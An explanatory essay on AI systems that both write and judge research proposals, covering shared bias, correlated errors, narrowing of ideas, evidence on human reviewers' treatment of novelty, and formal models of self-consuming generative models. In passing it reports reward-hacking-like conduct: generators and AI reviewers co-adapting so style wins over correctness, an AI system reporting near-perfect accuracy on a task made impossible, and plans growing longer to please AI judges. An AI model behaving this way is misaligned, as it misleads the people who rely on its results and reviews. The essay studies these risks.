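# When AI writes research proposals and AI evaluates them: shared bias and the narrowing of science

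## What a closed loop of AI proposals and AI evaluation is

A closed loop of AI proposals and AI evaluation is a process in which AI produces research ideas, AI selects among them, and the selection shapes what the AI produces next. The model or system that writes the proposal or paper is the generator, and the one that scores, ranks or accepts it is the judge. Both are usually large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sometimes they are the same model. This overlap is a concern because a judge with the generator's preferences and blind spots may let its errors through and mark down its unusual ideas. Each round of selection may then strengthen the bias of the last. Most studies cover only one part of the loop, so it is still uncertain how much this happens in practice.

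### From an idea to a published result

Research usually starts with a proposal that sets out a question, a method for answering it and a cost. The researcher sends it to a funder, such as a government agency or a charity. The funder asks other specialists to score the proposal and comment on it, a process called peer review, and a panel uses the scores to decide which projects get money. The funded researchers do the work and write a paper, and a journal or conference runs its own peer review before publishing it.

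Publication feeds back into proposals. Other researchers borrow a published paper's methods and cite it to show that their next project is feasible, and applicants who lost study the applications that won. Science had this feedback long before AI, and much of it is just researchers building on what worked. AI makes the feedback cheaper and faster, and allows one program to both write and evaluate proposals.

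AI entered reviewing in large part because human reviewers are overloaded. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ICLR, a big machine-learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 edition. In the Stanford HAI interview *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer*, the interviewee calls human reviewers "very much overburdened" and describes AI as a quick critic that authors can consult before they submit.

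### How a language model writes and scores

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. In a stage called pretraining, developers run it over a large body of writing and adjust it until it predicts well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels for true and false. The model learns regular patterns such as spelling very well, but it does badly on facts that appear rarely and follow no pattern. Research literature is similarly uneven. A standard question appears with a standard method thousands of times, while an unusual pairing appears once or never, so the model is more likely to produce the standard one.

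A user describes a topic, and the model continues the text with a proposal. To have a proposal scored, the user likewise supplies it with some criteria and an instruction to review it, and the model continues with a review that includes a number. Unless someone adds an outside test, that number is based on patterns in text. Developers can also build the model into an agent, which Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes as a system that breaks a goal into steps, uses databases and tools, and corrects errors as it goes.

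A second stage, post-training, tilts the model further towards the ordinary. Here people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same rating for correctness, and checked whether raters still found the more typical answer more helpful. They did. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the rater's reward, leaving out a noise term, as

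$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $r_{\text{true}}$ its real usefulness, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the model gave the answer before post-training. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, came out at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model supplied the probabilities. If developers then train the model to maximise this reward, the best solution is

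$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely developers hold the new model to the old one. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, and two ideas are equally good, but the original model would produce the routine one nine times as often as the odd one. After post-training it produces the routine one 81 times as often.

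The ratings in that test were for general helpfulness, so applying the result to research proposals is an inference. The loss of variety is also not inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models were more varied than the target they were meant to match.

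### One proposal, all the way round

A hypothetical company wants to know why its batteries lose capacity in the cold, so it sets up an AI system to find out without supervision.

1. The generator writes fifty one-page proposals. Forty-five of them test chemical additives, because most of the papers in its archive do. Proposal 12 compares a new additive with a standard one, but it has a flaw: the plan charges the two groups of cells at different speeds, which could produce a difference by itself. Proposal 31 is an outlier. It suggests that the cold makes the casing squeeze the cell.
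2. The judge, which is the same model with reviewing instructions, scores all fifty. Proposal 12 reads like a great many published papers and gets 8 out of 10. The review does not mention the charging speeds. Proposal 31 gets a 5 for "limited prior evidence", which is accurate, since nobody has looked.
3. The system runs the top five as computer simulations. The simulation of proposal 12 uses the mismatched charging speeds and shows a benefit. The generator writes a paper about it and the judge accepts the paper.
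4. The paper goes into the archive, and proposal 12 goes into a file of successful examples.
5. In the next round the generator draws on both. It writes 48 additive proposals, several of which copy the charging speeds, and none about casings.

The generator and the judge both missed the charging speeds. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. If a judge's errors are correlated with the generator's, its second opinion is much less useful than it appears.

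An external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on a model's opinion, would have helped here. If someone put real cells in a freezer and charged them all at the same speed, the benefit would vanish. But such a check only helps with proposals that get tested. Proposal 31 was rejected before that stage, so no experiment can reveal that rejecting it was a mistake.

### Three routes by which selection feeds back

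The quickest way to close the loop is within a single run of one system, as in the battery system. No retraining is needed because the scores decide which ideas the system keeps and builds on. The AI Scientist, a research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, includes a simulated peer review of its own output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a generator and its paired reviewer can adapt to each other until the reviewer approves the generator's style whether or not the content is correct. This would be an extreme case of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score text by itself or by similar models higher than its quality warrants.

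The loop can also close more slowly through institutions, as applicants learn which proposals win. AI agents can draw on a researcher's past papers, the funder's criteria and previously successful applications, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). If reviewers also rely on AI, the winning proposals will increasingly be those an AI scores highly, and the next applicants will copy them. Liu and colleagues add a reason why reviewers would rely on AI. In their mathematical model, low-effort papers designed to get accepted increase the workload, and overworked reviewers fall back on surface signs of quality, which those papers are good at displaying. The model uses illustrative inputs and does not forecast what will happen at any actual conference.

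The third route is training, in which later models learn from work that earlier models wrote or selected. Ho, Liu and colleagues tested part of this directly in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026). They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and used it to review the 2024 papers. Then they trained successors on different mixtures of official and AI-generated reviews, keeping everything else the same, and compared them on 2,000 held-out papers.

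| Measure | Successor trained on official reviews only | Successor trained on AI reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Share of ratings that were 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Average distance in meaning between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Exact match with official recommendations | 74.55% | 72.53% |

The ratings are compressed into a narrow band and separate strong work from weak less well. Agreement with the official recommendations (last row) fell by only about two percentage points, so a check of accuracy alone would reveal little wrong with this judge. Ho and colleagues also trained a second generation of judges. Earlier exposure to AI reviews amplified the narrowing only when the new training data also contained AI reviews. When the new data contained only official reviews, successors with and without that earlier exposure varied about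 equally. The experiment covered judges over two generations and did not directly test whether proposals narrow in the same way.

Published AI-written papers can also become training data for later models. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that null results and failed replications would disappear first as this happens, although its figures for how fast the distortion compounds are rough estimates.

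Training against an AI judge can also improve a generator. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the original model graded. Human experts in machine learning preferred the new plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. The loop drew on outside information, though. The research goals came from human work, and the grader used checklists that another model had extracted from published papers and that the generator could not see. Even so, the plans started to grow longer early in training, partly because AI judges tend to favour length, and the team had to impose a limit.

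### Three different harms

People who discuss the loop often run together three harms that need separate measurements.

One error a judge can make is to approve flawed work, as with proposal 12. The false-positive rate is the share of flawed proposals that a judge approves. Real systems produce work of this kind. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a test in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues added noise to a dataset to make a perfect score impossible. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 95% accuracy and sometimes 100%. A judge that reads only the finished paper would see an excellent result. In an audit that Liu and colleagues cite, an auditor detected hidden problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone, and with 81.5% accuracy when it also had the records of the work.

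Rejecting sound but unusual work is a separate failure, and it is much harder to count because the rejected project usually never happens. Human reviewers also have a record of being cautious about unusual work. A stricter judge may well approve fewer flawed proposals but reject more sound, unusual ones, since unusual proposals tend to have less evidence behind them.

The remaining harm is diversity collapse, a fall in the variety of a set of ideas that can happen even when each idea scores well on its own. For example, fifty proposals can all be sound and deserve a score of 8 out of 10, but still be versions of the same idea. A judge that reads proposals one at a time cannot detect this.

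Reviews can become uniform as well. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026), Cornel Nesseler, a professor at the University of Stavanger, describes a case from his work as a guest editor. He picked two reviewers for their knowledge of theory, but both reports focused on statistical method, followed much the same structure and ended by asking for more on ethics, which the paper already covered. He concluded that AI had probably written large parts of both. He had no proof, and this is only one paper, but an author who wants to get past such reviewers knows to give more space to statistical method and ethics.

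### The case for worry and the case against it

Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, imagines AI agents writing applications and other agents, trained on the same material, reviewing them. He told a webinar covered by Times Higher Education that such a system would no longer evaluate ideas: "It's just going to measure how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded." Even before then, he expects AI to make it harder to tell strong applications from weak ones, because polished writing improves the weakest applications but not the best.

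There is some direct evidence that the components of such a loop exist. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals roughly a point higher than human-written ones, and that human reviewers showed no such bias. The underlying ideas came from humans and were identical across versions, so the gap reflects the planning and writing and does not show that AI reviewers prefer AI ideas.

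Defenders of AI evaluation point out that the alternative is poor, because human reviewers are tired, inconsistent and often reluctant to offend. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run a service that pays academics to review their colleagues' drafts, expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that they found the opposite. They compared 134 human reviews with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors who looked at ten random pairs preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

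The perfect score came from an AI judging an AI, which is the arrangement in dispute, so the editors' verdict is stronger evidence, even though the sample is small. However, the editors were judging the quality of reviews, and a review can correctly list every weakness of a proposal and still lead a panel to fund the wrong one. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push science towards homogeneous arguments and conclusions.

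Defenders of AI judging respond that the judge can be told to reward novelty. Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), suggest in RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that funders could use AI tools that look for novelty and potential impact. Instructions can change what a generator writes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability attached to each, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. That result does not show whether an AI judge can tell a promising strange idea from a worthless one, which is a harder question.

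Consistency also has a drawback that its advocates tend to leave out. Human panels disagree with each other, so an applicant turned down by one funder may succeed at the next. If every funder used the same consistent judge, the second application would meet the same objection as the first.

### How closed the loop is today

People still make the decisions at most funders. RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* calls the combination of AI applicants and AI reviewers a "near-future risk". But some reviewers may already be using AI unofficially. When Nesseler raised his suspicion that reviewers had used AI, the chief editor told him to treat their reports as genuine as long as they had not ticked the box declaring AI use.

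Many arrangements automate only the writing or only the reviewing of research. Carl, an AI system from Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted at an AI conference in 2025, with varying amounts of human help, but Undark notes that humans did the reviewing. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-authored papers, used AI for both writing and reviewing. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) reports that three AI systems produced 830 reviews of 315 papers there.

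Few research systems run the whole cycle. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* places only nine in its closed-loop category. In seven, a mechanical check closes the loop, such as running a program to see whether it works. An eighth is closed only by its authors' account. The ninth, a materials-science system called CAMEO, predates language models and had its results confirmed by physical experiment. A mechanical check protects against approving flawed work, but only on questions that a machine can mark, which excludes most of what a funder has to decide. The survey describes a loop without outside checks as "an LLM judging an LLM".

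## How human reviewers treat unusual proposals

An AI judge that rejects unusual ideas makes things worse only if human reviewers would have treated those ideas better, and it isn't clear that they would. Some evidence suggests that human reviewers mark down the most novel grant proposals, but it is weaker than people often assume. At journals, novel papers even seem to have a small advantage. Human reviewers also disagree with each other a great deal, which gives unusual ideas limited protection.

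### A grant competition run as an experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a real competition at a US medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with the school's administrators to invite short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system, and received 150. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school as reviewers, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing.

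To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard index for medical papers. A typical proposal had about 12 terms, giving 66 possible pairs. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers. For example, a plan to study a hormone disorder with a technique that nobody had used on it would add a new pair.

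Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and proposal features such as length. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this drop. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read which proposal, but nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so the study is not quite the randomised evidence of a bias against novelty that people often cite it as. The adjusted result also covers only applicants from inside the university, which leaves 689 scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may be only ten or so. In the raw data, the correlation between novelty and score was close to zero (−0.03), so the penalty depends on the adjustments being right. Nobody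 knows how good the proposals really were, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average.

The random assignment does establish that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own work. Reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about a point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Specialists are probably harsher because they notice more faults. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

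### Novel papers take longer to be recognised

If reviewers do underrate novel work, later readers may eventually correct them. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested this on research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list put together two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to journals from distant fields:

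$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs } (i,j)} (1 - \cos_{ij})$$

Here $\cos_{ij}$ is high when journals $i$ and $j$ tend to appear in reference lists alongside the same other journals. One example is a paper showing how valproic acid, an old epilepsy drug, acts on an enzyme that helps control genes. Nine of the 861 journal pairs in its references were new, and the discovery prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

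*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016), an earlier summary by the same team, covers about a million papers. Only 11% made any new combination. Papers in the most novel 1% of their field had 40% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited after 14 years. They were less likely than ordinary papers to be top-cited in their first three years, but moved ahead from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. The most novel papers also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor (a measure of average citations) was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

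These are published papers, so they give no information about proposals that reviewers turned down. The 2017 measure also counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years, which excludes trivial combinations but also some novel ideas that nobody took up. The citation delay still matters for AI judging, because a developer who trains or tests a judge on which papers were well cited after two or three years would teach it to undervalue the work that takes longest to catch on.

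### Journals seem to like novelty

Novel manuscripts do better at journals than the worry about conservative reviewers suggests. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained review records for about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals: the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 in the physical sciences. They measured novelty by how unusual the pairs of journals in a manuscript's references were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

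Teplitskiy and colleagues separately measured how conventional a manuscript's typical journal pair was. The most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth, a larger effect than that of novelty. A paper can score high on both novelty and conventionality if most of its references are standard and a few are unusual. So the safest way to publish a new idea seems to be to combine it with mostly familiar ones, although less conventional papers did better at *Cell*.

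Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. The outside reviewers were roughly neutral overall, but among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the gap was 18 points. This suggests that a funder worried about cautious reviewers should examine who makes the final decision and what that person wants.

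Missing data could make the journals look more receptive to novelty than they were. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to calculate novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts that they could not trace to a later publication, including about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If the most novel rejected manuscripts were also the least likely to be published elsewhere, the true advantage of novelty would be smaller than measured, and novelty might even be a disadvantage.

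The two findings can both be right, because a finished paper has results and a proposal does not. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers value ideas that would change their minds, which are by definition ideas they currently doubt. Data in a paper can overcome that doubt, while an applicant can only promise to collect some. Even unbiased reviewers would then favour novelty in papers and reject it in proposals. If this is correct, replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't solve the problem, since the AI lacks the same data.

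### How much reviewers agree, and how well they choose

Reviewers of the same proposal tend to agree only weakly. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had access to the scores for 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The average correlation between two reviewers of the same application was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means none. They also cite a correlation of 0.2 from Jerrim and De Vries's earlier analysis of 4,000 social science proposals. In the medical school competition, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between generous and harsh reviewers explained 19%.

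Conferences have tested the same thing by reviewing submissions twice. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Even when reviewers agree little with one another, their scores can predict a grant's later output better than the applicant's record alone. Li and Agha (2015) compared review scores with later output for 137,215 grants funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most cited 1%.

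But the scores are a poor guide to how any single grant will perform. The median grant in that data led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291 because a few grants led to far more. A later re-analysis of applications in the top 20 percentiles confirmed the correlation but found that the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Both analyses cover only funded projects, so neither can show how many good ideas the reviewers rejected. Citations are also a poor early measure of novel work, which gathers them slowly at first.

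### When disagreement protects an unusual idea

All this noise could have a benefit, since an unusual idea that one funder's reviewers dismiss may appeal to the next funder's. How well this works depends on how much of the error reviewers share. A simple way to write the score that reviewer $j$ gives to proposal $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = q_i - b\,n_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the proposal's real quality, $n_i$ is its novelty, $b$ is a penalty on novelty that all reviewers share, and $e_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal error. Adding reviewers and averaging their scores cancels the personal errors but leaves the shared penalty untouched. Boudreau and colleagues make this point about their own results: if reviewers undervalue novel proposals, no amount of averaging will fix it.

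Suppose an unusual proposal deserves a 7, just enough to win funding, but every reviewer takes off 2 points for strangeness. Suppose also that their individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the spread left in the medical school's scores after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. The applicant tries five funders.

| How each funder decides | Chance that at least one says yes |
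|---|---|
| One independent reviewer | 47% |
| The average of four independent reviewers | 5% |
| The same single judge everywhere, always giving the same score | 12% |

A single attempt with one reviewer succeeds 12% of the time, and four more attempts add nothing if the same judge scores them all. Disagreement among reviewers helps a lot when one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded, but very little when a panel averages its scores. Many funders do something closer to averaging. Disagreement also gives a dull proposal that deserves a 5 the same 47% chance in the first row, and it only helps people who try again. Boudreau and colleagues cite older research in which applicants abandoned between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them.

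Human reviewers don't seem to disagree more about novel work than about other work, although this argument assumes they do. In the medical school competition, scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for reviewers' recommendations on novel manuscripts. Luck therefore plays about the same role for an unusual proposal as for any other, and there is no sign that unusual proposals attract more passionate supporters.

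Reviewers from other fields might help, but the evidence is thin. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers whose expertise was further from a proposal's topic penalised novelty less than specialists did. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and all their reviewers were medical researchers at one university. Wang and colleagues' findings are more encouraging. Papers they classed as novel were more likely than ordinary ones to become highly cited in other fields, but not in their own. This suggests that a reviewer from another discipline may see value that an additional reviewer from the proposal's own discipline would miss.

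Panel members agree with each other more than separate reviewers do. In the UK data, the average correlation between two panel members was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for reviewers, even though the panels saw only the stronger applications. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may share a norm for using the scale. But panel members also read the reviewers' scores before giving their own, and people who have seen the same scores tend to agree whatever their norms are. Reviewers can also share a bias about the applicant, as Wennerås and Wold found against women in Swedish grant data.

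Replacing many reviewers with several AI models would lose even this limited protection if the models' errors were strongly correlated.

### The case for using AI to correct the bias

Some researchers think the human system is bad enough that AI would be an improvement. *Breaking the gatekeepers*, a 2025 perspective article on biomedical funding, argues this most directly. It reports that researchers under 40 received 43% of the NIH's standard research grants in 1980 but only 29% in 2010. It also says that applicants need preliminary results to win a grant, but need a grant to get those results. Kary Mullis invented the standard method for copying DNA, but the NIH turned down an early proposal he made for it.

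The proposed remedy is an AI system that could compare a proposal with the whole literature and flag combinations of ideas that no panel member would recognise as new. Developers could hide the applicant's name and university from it. They could also test it for bias and adjust it, which is hard to do with a committee of senior professors.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a statistic on how novel each proposal is, which can be calculated without a language model by counting new pairs of index terms. Hiding names could plausibly help younger applicants, who have less of a reputation. It is less likely to help new ideas, because the reviewers in the medical school study didn't know the applicants' names and still gave novel proposals lower scores.

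*Breaking the gatekeepers* also overstates the evidence for the human bias it aims to correct. It claims that reviewers in the medical school experiment gave lower scores to the more novel of two equally good proposals, but nobody had measured how good the proposals were. The fall in the share of younger grant winners has other possible causes, including longer training, which the article itself mentions. It proposes that the AI ignore prestige, but also that it be given publication histories, citations and past funding, all of which older scientists have more of. Developers would have to correct for that advantage deliberately.

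The bigger difficulty is judging whether a new combination is any good, which is much harder than finding one. Liu and colleagues cite a discouraging early result from Machado's 2026 study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not. This doesn't prove that human reviewers are fair to strange ideas, since a reviewer who calls a proposal "novel" may partly mean that they like it, and measuring novelty by counting new keyword pairs could give a different result. But if AI corrected for human caution, we would expect the opposite pattern.

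## Formal models of how a shared bias grows

If a generator and a judge share a bias, flaws can get through in a single round. Over many rounds, the bias can also remove whole kinds of idea from the pool. Researchers have studied this slower process mathematically, though mostly for image generators and chatbot users rather than science. In most of their models, whatever selection favours takes over unless fresh material keeps coming in from outside. None of the models can predict how fast this would happen at a real funder, because nobody has measured the inputs they need.

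### Why a second check may add little

Suppose a generator overlooks a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, and so does the judge. If their misses are independent, both overlook it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both overlook it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

$p$ is the chance that each model misses the flaw. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 when the models' misses are independent and 1 when they always miss the same flaws. The first term, $p^2$, is the 9% from before. The second term is the amount that correlation adds, which is at most $p(1-p)$, when $\rho$ is 1. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both models miss the flaw is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%.

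Out of 100 chances to make this mistake, the generator leaves 30 flaws in its proposals. An independent judge would catch 21 of them, while the correlated judge catches about 8.

Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. A correlation of 0.6 arises, for example, if all models react identically to 60% of flaws and independently to the other 40%. The models then all miss the same 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of flaws, and extra judges cannot bring the miss rate below that. A third check lowers it only from 21.6% to 19.1%, whereas three independent checks would miss just 2.7%. The 0.6 is invented, and the true correlation will depend on the models and the task.

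### How a mild preference compounds

The next example concerns ideas rather than errors. Suppose 10% of the proposals in a pool are unconventional but just as good as the rest. The judge approves 30% of the unconventional proposals and 50% of the others. The generator then writes a new pool with the same mix as the approved proposals.

After one round the unconventional share is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.45), or about 6.3%. Every later round multiplies the odds of a proposal being unconventional by the same factor, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6:

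$$\frac{u_t}{1-u_t} = \frac{u_0}{1-u_0}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^t$$

where $u_t$ is the unconventional share after $t$ rounds. The table compares this with a version in which 20% of each new pool comes from the original mix.

| Round | Whole pool copies what the judge approved | 20% of the pool comes from the original mix |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 5.5% |
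| 3 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Eventually | 0% | 3.9% |

How quickly the pool narrows depends on the ratio of the two approval rates, not on their levels. A judge that approves 3% and 5% narrows it as quickly as one that approves 30% and 50%. A milder bias leads to the same result more slowly. With approval rates of 45% and 50%, the share takes about 24 rounds to fall to 0.9%. That many rounds of an annual grant competition would take 24 years, but an automated system could run them in an afternoon.

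Small pools make the loss of unconventional ideas worse. If these ideas make up 0.9% of proposals, a pool of fifty contains less than one on average, and once a pool contains none, copying can't bring them back.

Fresh material stops the decline but doesn't undo the bias. In the right-hand column, the unconventional share can never drop below 2%, because a fifth of every pool is fresh material, 10% of which is unconventional. But even if half of every pool were fresh, the share would settle at about 7.2% rather than return to 10%.

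Slower copying, by contrast, only delays the decline. If half of each new pool copied the approved mix while the other half repeated the *previous* pool, the share would be 3.5% after five rounds and would keep falling toward zero, because the previous pool has already narrowed.

### Retraining on what people pick

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a much more general version of this result. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for instance, offers a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and some of the chosen pictures end up in datasets for training later models. One round of their process goes like this:

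1. The current model produces $K$ candidates.
2. A user picks one. Each candidate $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, which measures how much users like it, and its chance of winning is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$.
3. Developers train the next model on the winners.

When $K$ is large, the chance that the next model produces $x$ is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over everything the current model produces. Outputs with an $e^r$ above this average become more common, and those below it become rarer. The example with unconventional proposals follows the same rule, with $e^r$ equal to 0.3 for those proposals and 0.5 for the rest.

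It follows from this rule that the average reward rises by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

In the example, the judge approves 48% of the first pool. The variance is 0.0036, so the approval rate for the second pool is 0.48 + 0.0036/0.48 = 48.75%. The gain comes entirely from replacing low scorers with high scorers, which uses up the variation. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for smaller $K$. Since the reward has a ceiling, the gains must shrink towards zero, and the variance with them, until only the top-scoring outputs remain.

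Over five rounds of the example, the proposals get no better and nearly all the unconventional ones disappear. The approval rate still rises from 48% to 49.8%, which anyone monitoring such a system by its scores could mistake for modest progress.

The pool can collapse to more than one output. If the judge scores ten topics equally, all ten survive in their original proportions. When the judge chooses from $K$ candidates, no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, so choosing the better of two proposals narrows the pool more slowly than choosing the best of fifty.

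When $K$ is large, $t$ rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to a single post-training run with $\beta = 1/t$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly post-training ties the new model to the original, so each extra round weakens that tie.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. At each step their model generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained on those. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate the output within ten steps, as expected.

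Their other test is more relevant to research proposals. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it predicted, so no class had an explicit advantage. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. By the same logic, a judge told to reward clarity could favour the topics that are easiest to write about clearly.

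### What real data does

The process changes if developers mix some original data into every round. If $f$ is the share of original data, the rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = f\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-f)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original distribution and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection makes $x$ more or less common. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than in the original data, but that the model stays within a fixed distance of that data. In the CIFAR-10 test with two-thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

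However, their guarantee applies only if the selected material makes up less than $1/K$ of the training data. That limit is 25% when users choose from four pictures and 2% when a judge chooses from fifty proposals. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the proposal example settled with 80% selected material, although well below its starting point.

Variety can also disappear without a judge. *Model collapse* is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. Ferbach and colleagues credit two teams, led by Shumailov and Alemohammad, with first demonstrating it when all the training data was synthetic. Part of the reason is chance. If 1% of a model's outputs are of some rare kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a successor trained on that sample has no examples of that kind to learn from. Unconventional research ideas are likely to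 be both rare and disliked by the judge, so they can be lost through sampling as well as selection.

In practice, science also uses more than one AI model, and some of them learn from each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's data. The two models still reach a stable state if both get enough real data. But adding more human-selected data to one model no longer reliably brings it closer to what its own users want, and can push it further away. So careful curation of its own training data doesn't fully protect a lab's model from the effects of other labs' models.

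### When the judge's preferences move as well

Ferbach and colleagues hold the judge's taste fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it drift towards whatever the model produces. They describe each output by a list of features, and the users' taste by a list of weights $w$ on those features. After every round the weights move a little towards the average features of the new model's output:

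$$w_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,w_t + \delta\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

where $\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$ is that average and $\delta$ is the speed of the drift. People see more of something, come to like it more, pick it more often and so see even more of it.

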